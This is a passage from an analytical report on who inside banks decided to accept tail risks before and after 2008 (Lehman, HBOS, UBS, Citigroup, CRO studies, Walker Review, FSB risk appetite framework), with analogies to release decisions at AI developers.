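The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an outside supervisor, also had a chance to intervene and arguably had the power to, but it left the decision to Lehman. Lehman had told the SEC in writing that its overall limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". In October 2007 SEC staff learned that the firm was more than 20% over it. They asked whether the right people inside Lehman knew about the breaches and did nothing else. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told Valukas that the agency had authority only over one Lehman subsidiary. Valukas disagreed, citing the supervision programme that Lehman had joined and Cox's earlier testimony about it.

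Valukas found no grounds for a lawsuit over these choices. American courts give executives wide freedom to make business decisions that turn out badly, and Lehman's executives had expected the deals to be profitable. They had done well by expanding during earlier market downturns. That success was poor evidence that the next decision would be safe, as it is for the manager who approves 50 risky releases without an accident.

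### HBOS and the dismissed risk manager

HBOS, a British bank formed from Halifax and Bank of Scotland, took government capital in October 2008, and Lloyds TSB then absorbed it. Moore (2009) says in *Paul Moore’s memo in full*, which he submitted to a parliamentary committee, that he was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS between 2002 and 2005. He oversaw executives' compliance with the regulator's rules and reported to the chief financial officer.

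Moore says he warned that HBOS was "going too fast" and that its aggressive sales and lending threatened customers and financial stability. According to The Herald, he maintains that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore presented his findings to the audit committee and the board. In evidence quoted by The Independent, Moore called Crosby the "original architect" of the expansion that ruined the bank.

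Crosby told a later parliamentary inquiry that the bank had made Moore's post redundant. Moore says this was impossible because the regulator required every bank to have someone in his role. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the dismissal in 2005 and found that Moore had not lost his job for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", as quoted in Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. But KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, which Moore told the Sunday Herald raised obvious questions. He pointed to the conflicts of interest that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had identified between accountants' oversight of banks and their commercial relationships with them.

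Nobody outside the bank can settle why Crosby dismissed Moore. Whatever the merits of Moore's complaint, the regulator's findings are firmer evidence that the risk department he worked with could not make the people running the bank listen. Compliance Monitor reports that the Financial Services Authority, the British regulator of the time, had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002. In December 2004, around the time of the dismissal, the regulator found that group risk still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

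HBOS is a weaker example than Lehman of executives accepting a risk against advice. Moore, who was responsible for regulatory compliance, warned about the pace of growth years before the bank failed. His warning was less specific than Antoncic's objection to a particular limit or Kirk's to a particular kind of loan. The executives who rejected Moore's view in 2004 had not necessarily seen an estimate of the losses that later caused the bank to fail, so they may not have accepted that risk in the strict sense of knowing about it and going ahead.

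### The firms that lost less

An account based only on these four banks leaves out the firms that did better. In the autumn of 2007, seven regulators from five countries compared eleven large banks and securities firms, some badly hurt and others not. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) does not name the firms, but it reports that some recognized the growing risks and reduced them, some recognized and accepted them, and some did not recognize them in time.

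At some of the more successful firms, managers took their concerns to the top as early as mid-2006, which gave the firms up to a year to sell or insure their positions while that was still affordable. Senior managers then planned for the whole firm rather than hoping that each business line would choose what was best for the firm. In the firms that did badly, business lines made some decisions in isolation and in some cases added to the risk. One unit might know that lenders were getting careless while another kept buying their loans. Some of the better firms used what their consumer lending businesses knew about defaults to decide how many mortgage securities to hold. Bowen was a possible source of such knowledge at Citigroup, but his warnings had no comparable effect.

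The better firms also distrusted the rating agencies and built their own ways to value complicated securities. Once the crisis began, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth. They looked at several measures of risk, sometimes including the face value of their positions, which for UBS would have been $50 billion.

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a firm that acted early. Its mortgage business lost money for about ten days in a row in late 2006. The losses were modest, but in December the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called in the traders and risk managers to go through their positions, and the firm decided to cut its mortgage exposure. A senior executive outside the trading desk thus used the desk's daily results to overrule it on how much risk to take. Goldman reduced its exposure partly by selling to other investors, who then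 bore the losses, so this was not a way of preventing harm in general. Goldman also had government help, taking $10 billion of capital in October 2008.

The Senior Supervisors Group reported that the independence of the risk department had not come up as a problem at any of the eleven firms, so formal independence does not explain why some did better than others. The successful firms had risk managers with authority who also talked often with the business heads. At some of the others, layers of hierarchy delayed or distorted information on its way up. This suggests that a board or chief executive can make a good decision about a tail risk only if the information reaches them in time and someone present is willing to doubt the official measure of the risk.

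### Two different failures

At UBS and Citigroup, business units accepted tail risks that the banks' leaders had not understood. Lehman's leaders, and probably those of HBOS, took risks against the advice of the people whose job was to warn them. Only the UBS and Citigroup cases count against decentralized risk ownership. Lehman had already centralized the crucial decisions, and the result was worse than what Kirk and Gelband would have chosen.

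Even the first pair supports moving decisions upward less than it seems to, because a senior decision-maker who shares the desk's mistaken belief gives no protection against it. Suppose that UBS and Citigroup had required their chief executives to approve any position with a face value above $10 billion. This might have worked at UBS, where leaders had rejected other risky business and the chief executive could have consulted auditors who understood how a super-senior slice could fail. At Citigroup, if we believe Prince, the chief executive would have approved the positions because he trusted the same rating as the desk.

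A fixed ceiling of $10 billion, with no exception for top ratings, would have limited the damage at both banks, regardless of who was in charge or what they believed. But such a ceiling also blocks many large positions that really are safe. And as Lehman showed, it works only if the people who want to exceed it cannot raise it. Valukas told Congress that Lehman's models had calculated the risk correctly and produced accurate warnings, and that management had changed the limits to suit its business goals.

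### What failed firms can and cannot prove

All of these inquiries began after the investigators knew the outcome. The Swiss commission wrote "with the benefit of hindsight" several times and insisted that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold. That is a little too strong, since some firms did cut their exposure in time, but hindsight does make the correct warnings look clearer than they were. Risk managers object to many deals, and most of those deals turn out fine. Nobody appoints an examiner when a chief executive overrules the risk officer and the firm makes money, so inquiries like these miss those cases.

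Studying only failed firms can also make a common practice look like a cause of failure. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 80 let their desks accept tail risks and 20 do not. Ten banks fail, eight from the first group and two from the second. The failure rate is 10% in both groups, so delegation made no difference, even though inquiries would find that eight of the ten failed banks had delegated. Without knowing how the surviving banks were organized, we can't tell whether UBS's arrangements made disaster more likely or were just what large banks did at the time.

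The Senior Supervisors Group avoided part of this problem by including successful firms. But it studied only eleven firms, and the regulators interviewed managers who already knew whether their firms had done well. Managers at firms that had done well would naturally remember good discussions. The group also judged success only up to the end of 2007, which was too early. Lehman reported record profits for that year and went bankrupt in September 2008.

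The same financial crisis hit all four banks, so they are not four independent tests. If American property prices had held up for another three years, the same decisions by the same people might have made Goldman look timid and Lehman look bold.

These objections apply less to the evidence about what happened inside each firm. Leaving a $50 billion position out of a bank's risk reports is a defect even if house prices keep rising, and so is raising a limit each time the firm reaches it. The inquiries are good evidence that both defects existed. We need data on many banks that did not fail to learn how often these defects lead to disaster, and whether banks that organize the decision differently do better.

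## Incentive theory and bank statistics on who should decide

Several research groups have compared large numbers of banks, including many that did not fail, to see whether the way a bank organizes its risk decisions matters. Their figures are easier to interpret with some theory. There are at least four reasons to expect a unit to accept more tail risk than the rest of its company would want. None requires dishonesty, and some apply to chief executives as much as to traders.

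### Time in post

If a trading unit holds a position with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, a manager who runs the unit for five years has a 95% chance of never seeing one (0.99^5 ≈ 0.951). As with the desk that sold insurance against a wave of defaults, the position may lose money on average while the manager reports a profit every year and then leaves it to a successor.

Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, observes that measuring true performance takes a very long time, "far exceeding the horizon set by the average manager's incentives". His example is hedge funds that bet on small price differences between bonds. In their worst month between 1990 and 1997, these funds lost an average of 2.58%. In September and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, they lost more than 6% each month. An investor could not have learned from the previous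 eight years of monthly results that losses of that size were possible.

Promotion can make the problem worse. Of 100 managers who each hold such a position for five years, about 95 will finish with better results than their cautious colleagues. A bank that promotes people for their results will gradually fill its senior ranks with people who took the risk and never saw it go wrong, many of whom will sincerely believe it is safe.

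### Limited personal loss

Rajan recounts that bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s were extremely conservative because they earned largely fixed salaries and knew that depositors might run if they made a serious mistake. Competition later led investors to reward investment managers for high returns, and these managers had more to gain from a good year than to lose from a bad one.

For example, a manager might get 10% of the unit's profit but pay nothing towards a loss. A safe strategy earns $10 million every year. A risky one earns $15 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $1 billion in the other. The risky strategy earns less on average, $4.85 million a year, but it raises the manager's average bonus from $1 million to almost $1.5 million because other people bear the loss.

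If the manager also had to pay 10% of any loss, the risky strategy would earn them only $485,000 a year on average, and the safe one would be more attractive. Rajan similarly suggests that managers put some of their own wealth at stake. This approach is limited because 10% of the loss in this example is $100 million, and few managers have that much to lose.

The personal loss is even smaller when competitors have taken the same risk. Rajan points out that a manager who follows competitors into a disaster can usually find a job at another fund. A manager who avoids the risk and earns less than competitors for several years may lose customers long before the disaster shows that the decision was right.

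### Adding up

If each of ten units in a company accepts a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 4.9% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). A board willing to accept 1% for the whole company would then have almost five times that, even though no unit looks reckless.

If the ten disasters were perfectly correlated, so that either all of them happened or none did, the chance of any disaster would fall back to 0.5%. The average would still be one disaster every 20 years.

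Whether independent or correlated risks are worse depends on what the company can survive. A bank that can absorb one such loss but not two has about a 0.11% chance of failing in any year if the risks are independent, and a 0.5% chance, more than four times as high, if they are perfectly correlated. But if even one disaster is intolerable, as in the example of the biological weapon, independent risks are worse because they make a disaster far more likely.

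It is also hard to tell in advance which case applies. Rajan cites a study by Chan and colleagues of the turmoil of 1998, when correlations that were zero or negative in normal times rose to one almost overnight. A unit cannot work this out from its own position, and a senior manager with ten reports that each give a figure of 0.5% cannot do so either without knowing what would cause each disaster.

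### The most optimistic judge

If a company lets any one of five people release a product, an unsafe product can reach the public even when four of them judge it correctly. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe product to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. Everyone in their model cares only about the common good, and each person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest estimate decides. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits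 to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

Inside a company, the curse can arise when a project team can ask several managers for approval and needs only one to agree. Bostrom and colleagues consider several remedies. If the five people in the example take a majority vote, at least three must be wrong for the product to go out, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening. If one of the five decides alone, the chance is 10%. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though nothing would then correct that person's mistakes.

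These figures assume that the five people's errors are independent. If all five rely on the same safety estimate, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a bad release is 10% under any of these rules, so a majority vote is no safer than letting one person decide.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If the product is safe and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, somebody will block it 41% of the time. With tail risks, blocking a good product usually does less harm than releasing a catastrophic one, so a company might reasonably accept more wrongful vetoes. But managers who lose two in five good products this way will probably look for ways around the vetoes.

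Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their case against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong, and many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better. The objection also seems much stronger when someone wants to speak out than when someone wants to risk other people's lives. A company can stop its units from accepting catastrophic risks on their own and still let any employee warn about them.

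### Which of these arguments apply at the top

If a company takes a 1% risk of disaster each year, a chief executive who stays five years has a 95% chance of leaving before a disaster happens, the same as a trading manager. A director who serves ten years has a 90% chance. But if the company keeps taking that risk for 50 years, it has about a 40% chance of at least one disaster. Moving the decision from a unit to the board might lengthen the decision-maker's horizon a little, but not nearly enough. Officials outside the company also leave their posts, and Rajan notes that elections give politicians short horizons too.

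Limited personal loss is just as serious a problem at the top, even if the board does exactly what shareholders want. Suppose the bank's shareholders have $300 million invested when it chooses between the safe and the risky strategy. A $1 billion loss would wipe out their investment and leave creditors or taxpayers to cover the other $700 million. The risky strategy is then worth $11.85 million a year to the shareholders, compared with $10 million for the safe one. A conscientious board would therefore choose the risky strategy, even though it is worth less than half as much as the safe one when everyone's losses are counted. Most victims of a catastrophe caused by AI would have no connection with the developer, so the gap between what its shareholders could lose and what everyone could lose would be far wider.

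Moving the decision upward does more to solve the other two problems. A chief executive who sees the risks of all ten units can stop approving them once the total reaches 1%, and with a single decision-maker, the outcome no longer depends on the most optimistic of five managers. But both problems return when there are several companies. If ten AI developers each accept an independent 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the public faces a 4.9% yearly chance, however carefully each chief executive has added up their own company's risks. And if any of five developers can release the same dangerous capability, whether it is released depends on the most optimistic of their chief executives.

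The theory therefore gives good reasons not to let a unit accept tail risks on its own authority, but much weaker reasons to trust the chief executive instead. On incentives alone, the best person to decide would be someone who answers to the people who would bear the loss.

### Banks with stronger risk departments

If incentives push units towards tail risk, banks whose risk departments can stand up to traders should take less of it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

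Ellul and Yerramilli gave each bank holding company a yearly score for the strength of its risk department. The score covered whether the company had a chief risk officer (CRO), whether the CRO was an executive officer and one of the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent director with experience in finance and whether it met more often than average. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

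Between 1995 and 2010, a company with a score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. The effect is modest, since the average company's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days and would fall by 4.1% to 4.4% with the stronger risk department. Companies that had stronger risk departments before the crisis also had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

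A cautious company may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful CRO, in which case the CRO need not have caused the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of lasting differences in culture. The companies with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk departments over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other companies did. To account for such differences, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each company with itself in different years, and the effect was larger. A company might still become nervous, then cut its risks and strengthen its CRO at the same time. They tried further methods and concluded that this could not be the whole explanation, but they say the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

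The result also depends on adjustments for size and other differences. Without them, the correlation between the score and tail risk was not statistically significant. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), reported that companies with stronger risk departments held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the later version, neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest companies. Losing the mortgage result matters because holding fewer of these securities would have been the most obvious way for a risk department to protect a bank in 2007.

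This measure is a poor guide to catastrophes because it covers the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 a year, and in most years those are bad days rather than disasters. The default-insurance desk, whose VaR was zero, might also barely affect the measure until it had to pay out. The figures for 2007 and 2008 do cover a real disaster, but it is only one case.

The score also does not show who could accept or refuse a risk. A CRO with high pay and a seat among the executives might have a veto, or might only give advice. Some banks may also have appointed a CRO purely for show. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, warns that banks could treat even a legally required risk committee and CRO as "nothing more than a nuisance". Companies only have to disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives, and the CRO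 was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. When the CRO was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive.

Other research broadly agrees that strong risk managers help. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and colleagues, who found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of the total pay given to top executives. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, found that companies performed significantly better when their boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite, and that these practices were strongly associated with tail risk. But the companies adopted the practices after regulators intervened, so closer supervision may explain part of the improvement.

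### Whom the risk officer reports to

A chief risk officer (CRO) who reports to the chief executive may have to criticize the person who sets her pay. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked at whether reporting to the board instead made a difference. They compared how 372 US banks organized themselves in 2006 with the banks' share prices and profits during the crisis.

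Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Neither having a CRO among the top executives nor having a separate risk committee made a significant difference to share returns. If these results are right, a CRO's access to the board matters more than the CRO's rank.

But they rest on very few banks. Aebi and colleagues had information on reporting lines for only 85 of the 372, mostly larger ones. In seven of these the CRO reported to the board, and in six to the chief executive. If two of the seven had stayed out of subprime mortgages for some unrelated reason, that alone might have produced much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no good way to rule out other differences between the banks as the explanation.

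In an online appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) included reporting to the board in their own score and got similar results. This does not confirm the finding, because the new score still mostly reflects the other six components.

Share returns are also a doubtful measure of a board's decisions about tail risk. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Erkens and colleagues of 296 financial firms in 30 countries. It found that firms whose boards were more independent had worse returns in the crisis, partly because they raised more new capital. Raising capital in a crisis is expensive for existing shareholders but makes a firm less likely to fail, so judging boards by share returns would treat a prudent decision as a bad one.

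The evidence on boards in general is mixed. In some of Aebi and colleagues' calculations, banks did significantly worse if more of their directors were independent or had experience in finance. They also cite Beltratti and Stulz, who found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse and suggest that these boards had pushed for risks that seemed profitable at the time. The example of the bank with $300 million of shareholders' money would lead us to expect this. But Cornett and colleagues studied about 300 US banks and found that those with more independent boards did better. It would be rash to assume from these studies that independence from management is enough to make a board refuse a tail risk.

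### Chief executives who lost their own money

In *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) studied 95 US banks and found no evidence that those whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with shareholders' interests performed better in the crisis. Some results suggest that they performed worse. Banks that gave their chief executives more stock options or a larger share of pay in cash bonuses did not perform worse. These findings are evidence against limited personal loss as the main cause of the crisis, because if it had been, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake should have done better.

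The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. In an earlier version of the paper, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) also found no evidence that the executives had hedged against a fall. People who expect a crash do not usually hold on to their shares, so most of these executives probably did not expect one. This makes it easier to believe Charles Prince's claim that he would not have questioned Citigroup's AAA-rated securities.

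Bhagat and Bolton (2011) dispute the conclusion that incentives were not to blame, arguing that executives' pay led them to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Research by Bebchuk and colleagues gives some support to this view, showing that the top executives of Lehman and Bear Stearns, another failed investment bank, had taken out large sums in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Losing a fortune in a crash does not prove that the gamble was bad for the executive. One who receives $100 million of shares, sells half at a high price and loses the rest is still $50 million better off.

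Even so, Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result counts against using shares to solve the problem. Ellul and Yerramilli also found no relationship between tail risk and how strongly a chief executive's pay depended on the share price or its volatility, after adjusting for other differences. Shares give a chief executive the same interests as shareholders, who do not bear the whole loss. And no pay package will make people avoid a risk they don't believe exists. Both points weaken the case for trusting the chief executive with the decision.

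### What gets lost on the way up

Banks let trading desks decide partly because the people at the top knew less, which remains a serious objection to moving decisions upward. In *Information Hard and Soft*, Liberti and Petersen define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and transmit, and independent of how it was collected. A company's debts and past payments are hard information, while a loan officer's sense that its owner is hiding something is soft information.

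In a simple example, 20 of 200 proposals are dangerous. The unit making the proposals can recognize 18 of the 20, but because it wants the profits, it goes ahead with half of those, as well as the two it missed, so 11 dangerous proposals go through. Head office has no such temptation, but it sees only the figures and recognizes just eight. It stops all eight, and the other 12 go through. Head office's better incentives do not quite make up for its worse information.

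Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied this loss of information using a bank's files on large corporate borrowers. The files contained the information the loan officer had collected and the final approver's decision. The further the approver was from the loan officer in the hierarchy, the less the decision depended on subjective information and the more on objective information.

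Loans sent to a higher level might differ from other loans, which could explain the pattern. To address this, Liberti and Mian (2006), an earlier version of the paper, used the bank's own approval rules. Such rules often have sharp steps, so very similar applications can go to different levels. The 2006 version also compared loans handled by the same officer. The pattern remained, and the drop in use was larger for more subjective information.

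This shows what information senior people use, but not whether they decide badly. They may be right to discount a loan officer's enthusiasm for a borrower if the officer wants the loan to go ahead.

In 2002 and 2003, after China joined the World Trade Organization, many of its banks delegated authority to individual loan officers. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that the banks' internal risk ratings then predicted loan outcomes better and had more influence on interest rates. Officers with more responsibility apparently worked harder to learn about borrowers. An earlier version, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2010), used data from one large state-owned bank and found that soft information counted for less when a higher branch had to approve the loan.

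The reform gave individual officers both more authority and more accountability, so it is hard to say which change improved the ratings. A bank might get much of the benefit by holding officers responsible for the quality of their ratings while someone else makes the final decision. China's banks may also have been changing in other ways as they prepared for foreign competition.

Research on smaller loans also finds local knowledge valuable. *Making Sense of Soft Information* reports that loans went bad less often when loan officers had recorded more soft information about the borrowers. In the randomized trial described in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Schoar and Paravisini gave credit committees at a small-business lender a computed score for each applicant. The committees became more productive, referred fewer decisions to managers and made more profitable loans. A good score from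 the centre can therefore make it safer to leave the decision with local staff.

### From ordinary loans to rare catastrophes

A bank with 10,000 loans and a default rate of 2% has 200 defaults a year. It can check whether its loan officers' ratings predicted them, and within a few years it will know whose judgment to trust. Qian and colleagues could measure the quality of ratings only because loans fail so often. An AI developer's safety team that estimates the catastrophic risk of a release at one in 10,000 will have no such record. A central score would be no easier to test, so the success of the scores in Schoar and Paravisini's trial gives little reason to rely on one here.

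Local staff may also have less of an advantage over head office when the danger comes from outside their area. A loan officer knows the borrower better than head office does. Staff on the UBS desk knew their contracts, but they had no special knowledge of whether house prices would fall across the United States.

AI testing is probably more like lending in this respect. A tester may strongly suspect that the filter on dangerous answers would have failed with another week of attempts. That is soft information, and if AI companies behave like the bank Liberti and Mian studied, it will count for less the higher the decision goes. The board will see "one in 10,000", which looks like hard information but is somebody's judgment expressed as a number. Hard information about rare catastrophes is often very scarce, so losing soft information could do even more damage than it does in lending.

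On the other hand, a decision-maker who knows less can compensate by refusing more often, and with catastrophic risks this may be well worth the lost profit. In the example of the 200 proposals, head office could refuse everything that looks at all doubtful. Suppose it then stops 18 of the 20 dangerous proposals instead of eight, but also 60 of the 180 safe ones. If these are ordinary loans, with a profit of $1 million on each safe one and a loss of $5 million on each bad one, the stricter rule avoids $50 million of losses but gives up $60 million of profit, so it is not worth adopting. If each dangerous proposal instead has an expected cost of $500 million, the rule prevents $5 billion of expected losses for the same $60 million.

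Evidence that delegation works for ordinary loans is therefore a poor guide to who should accept catastrophic risks. But the stricter rule helps only if whoever has final authority is willing to give up the $60 million, and a chief executive with competitors and a five-year horizon may refuse.

Qian and colleagues also found that ratings predicted outcomes better when the loan officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together for longer. Soft information may reach the next level up intact if the two people know each other well. This suggests that the person with the power to accept a tail risk should not share in the unit's profits but should talk to its staff every week. But after a few years of friendly conversation, the approver may come to believe whatever the unit believes.

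## How regulators reassigned authority in banks after 2008

After the crisis, regulators wanted every large bank to have someone who knew the business units well, did not share in their profits and could refuse their risks. They mostly gave this job to the chief risk officer (CRO), and they made the board responsible for deciding how much risk the whole bank should take. Before 2008, UBS's board had already set a ceiling on risk, and Lehman Brothers had a CRO who argued unsuccessfully against its largest loans. The reforms tried to make board limits and CROs harder to ignore.

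### The Walker Review

In February 2009 the British prime minister asked Sir David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review how the country's banks were governed. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker (2009) pointed out that banks in the same markets and under the same regulations had fared very differently, and he attributed the difference to how they were run.

Walker recommended that each large listed bank set up a board risk committee, separate from the audit committee. Audit committees were overloaded and mostly looked backwards, at accounts and controls. Walker thought the worst failures had come from poor information, poor analysis and risks that directors had never considered. Banks had well-tried techniques for risks they could measure consistently from year to year, but these helped little where past experience was misleading. The new committee was to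 focus on current and future risks, including unfamiliar ones, and to understand what circumstances would make the bank fail. If a new product left the committee or the board "uncomprehending or undecided", the bank should delay or abandon it. This is a good rule for tail risk, but it would not have helped at UBS, where the desk sought approval one deal at a time and nobody presented the super-senior slices to the board as a new business.

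Walker wanted the chief risk officer (CRO) to be completely independent of the business units. The CRO would judge whether a product launch or the pricing of risk in a particular deal fitted the board's tolerance for risk, and would have "a power of veto where necessary". Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's CRO, had lacked such a veto. The bank would need the board's prior agreement to remove the CRO, and the chairman of the board or of its pay committee would have to approve the CRO's pay.

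Paul Moore, the former HBOS risk manager, and Peter Hamilton went further, proposing that risk, compliance and internal audit report to a dedicated non-executive director instead of to executives. This director would meet the regulator at least four times a year. Walker rejected the proposal as the product of "very specific circumstances". In his view, a CRO whose concerns the executives ignored should go to the chairman of the risk committee or of the board, and to the regulator only if those chairmen were also inattentive. That approach depends heavily on the two chairmen. Moore had taken his findings to HBOS's audit committee and board, and by his account the chief executive then fired him.

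Walker also acknowledged a problem that better boards cannot solve. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while taxpayers' liability had turned out to be unlimited. He wrote that running the bank with as much debt as the regulator allowed may have been "an entirely rational calculation" for some boards. His solution was tougher capital requirements, and he did not want regulators to take over the board's role.

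### What supervisors found banks had not done

A year later, supervisors from ten countries checked banks' progress by interviewing directors, chief executives, CROs and business heads at 14 large financial firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) reported that most of the firms had a written statement of their risk appetite, but more than half said it had been in effect for a year or less. Many boards took no active part in writing the statement, and most accepted whatever information managers chose to give them. One director complained that he still could not depend on many of his colleagues to think through difficult risks with him.

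Few firms could add up their exposures accurately within one business day, and some needed days or weeks. Using stress tests to set limits was also uncommon, so a desk that sold insurance against a wave of defaults and had a value at risk (VaR) of zero might have been able to grow without asking for approval.

The supervisors heard of cases where a risk appetite had changed a decision. One firm had adopted the principle that its board and senior managers must understand every risk, so it left a profitable business that it did not understand well and in which other firms later lost large sums. Another firm halved its stock of subprime assets before the crisis because it was scaling back everything outside its main business. The firms reported these cases themselves, after they knew the outcomes. Some firms, usually those with less developed frameworks, could not name any decision that their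 framework had influenced.

By early 2013 banks had new committees and job titles, but many still did not meet supervisors' criteria for risk governance. For the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), national supervisors assessed 36 banks and securities firms against common criteria. Nearly half did not meet all the criteria for the risk committee's duties and for the risk department. Nearly 65% of firms in emerging and developing economies did not meet all the criteria for the risk department. Almost all the firms now had a firm-wide chief risk officer (CRO), and most CROs reported directly to the chief executive. But only a few firms involved the chairman of the risk committee in assessing the CRO's performance, and only a few included risk objectives in staff assessments. Supervisors also needed to improve, since those in several countries met bank boards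 only once a year or when a need arose.

### The risk appetite framework

Banks and supervisors also used the same words to mean different things. The Financial Stability Board's November 2013 principles set out common definitions, four of which are easiest to explain with an invented bank.

The bank could lose $3 billion in a severe recession before its capital fell below the legal minimum. This is its risk capacity, the most risk it can take without breaking constraints such as that minimum. The board decides that the bank should risk losing no more than $2 billion, which is its risk appetite. The chief executive, the CRO and the chief financial officer divide most of that into risk limits of $800 million for trading, $700 million for business loans and $400 million for mortgages. The bank's latest stress test shows that the three divisions would lose $700 million, $550 million and $250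 million. The total, $1.5 billion, is its risk profile, an estimate of its risk at that moment.

The Financial Stability Board gave each level of the bank separate duties:

| Who | Ordinary duties | Duties after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves the appetite for the whole bank and compares the risk profile with it | Discusses the breach and makes sure that managers act on it |
| Chief executive | Proposes the appetite with the CRO and chief financial officer, and turns it into limits | Has a policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches |
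| CRO | Approves the divisions' limits with the chief executive and chief financial officer, and monitors them independently | Tells the chief executive and the board about any material breach that could take the bank over its appetite |
| Heads of business lines | Manage their units' risks within the approved limits | Tell the CRO and senior managers promptly, and reduce the risk |
| Internal audit | Assesses whether the whole framework works | Checks that the others found and reported the breach |

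When it sets the bank's risk appetite, the board is supposed to consider customers' interests, its duty to shareholders, and capital and other regulatory requirements. The list doesn't separately include taxpayers or the wider economy, which depend on the regulator to have set those requirements high enough.

### One breach from start to finish

Suppose a desk in the trading division starts selling much more insurance against bond defaults. The division's loss in the stress test rises from $700 million to $900 million, which is $100 million over its limit. The head of trading should notice and report this, and the CRO's staff should notice it without her help because they monitor the limits themselves. But the stress test shows a breach only if it assumes that the insured bonds default. If it assumes a mild recession in which they all pay, the division stays within its limit. The CRO is responsible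 for the quality of the measurements, so at least the desk no longer controls them.

At the firms in the February 2013 review, the business unit then had to explain the breach to the risk management committee or the board, depending on the breach's size and nature, and produce a plan of action. Whether the board hears about this breach depends partly on the CRO's judgment. The bank's total has risen to $1.7 billion, still $300 million below its risk appetite. One CRO might think the bank is now at risk of exceeding its appetite and go to the board at once, while another might settle the matter with the chief executive.

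The head of trading wants to keep the position rather than sell it, so she asks for a higher limit, which she cannot grant herself. The Financial Stability Board allows a bank to raise one unit's limit if the bank as a whole stays within its appetite, for example by using part of a limit that another unit does not need. The mortgage division is using only $250 million of its $400 million limit, so the bank could move $100 million of that limit to trading. Approval is up to "senior management and the board as appropriate", so each bank writes its own rule. The chief executive, CRO and chief financial officer approve the divisions' original limits, so they would probably decide this request too. Some banks in the February review let a unit exceed its limit if the bank as a whole stayed within its appetite, while others did not allow it.

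If the head of trading asks for $1.4 billion, executives cannot meet the request just by moving limits between divisions. Even if the other two divisions gave up all their unused room, the total would be $2.2 billion, which exceeds the bank's risk appetite. The bank would have to shrink another business, or the board would have to raise the appetite. Executives can therefore let one division take a little more risk, but only the board can let the whole bank take more than it had planned.

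One firm that the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed had breached its value-at-risk limit, and at the height of the crisis the business asked the board to raise it. The board's risk committee refused, and its chairman then spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the business brought its exposure back within the limit. Lehman, by contrast, had responded to its own breaches by raising the limit.

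A risk appetite framework would not have stopped Lehman from taking more risk again, since its board had agreed that it should. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that a risk appetite loses its value if a bank keeps changing it to justify each new opportunity. It suggested formally recording every change, so that a bank could not drift into more risk without anyone having decided on it. But Lehman's executives had made their decisions deliberately, so a better record would mainly have made them easier to blame afterwards.

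### The American version

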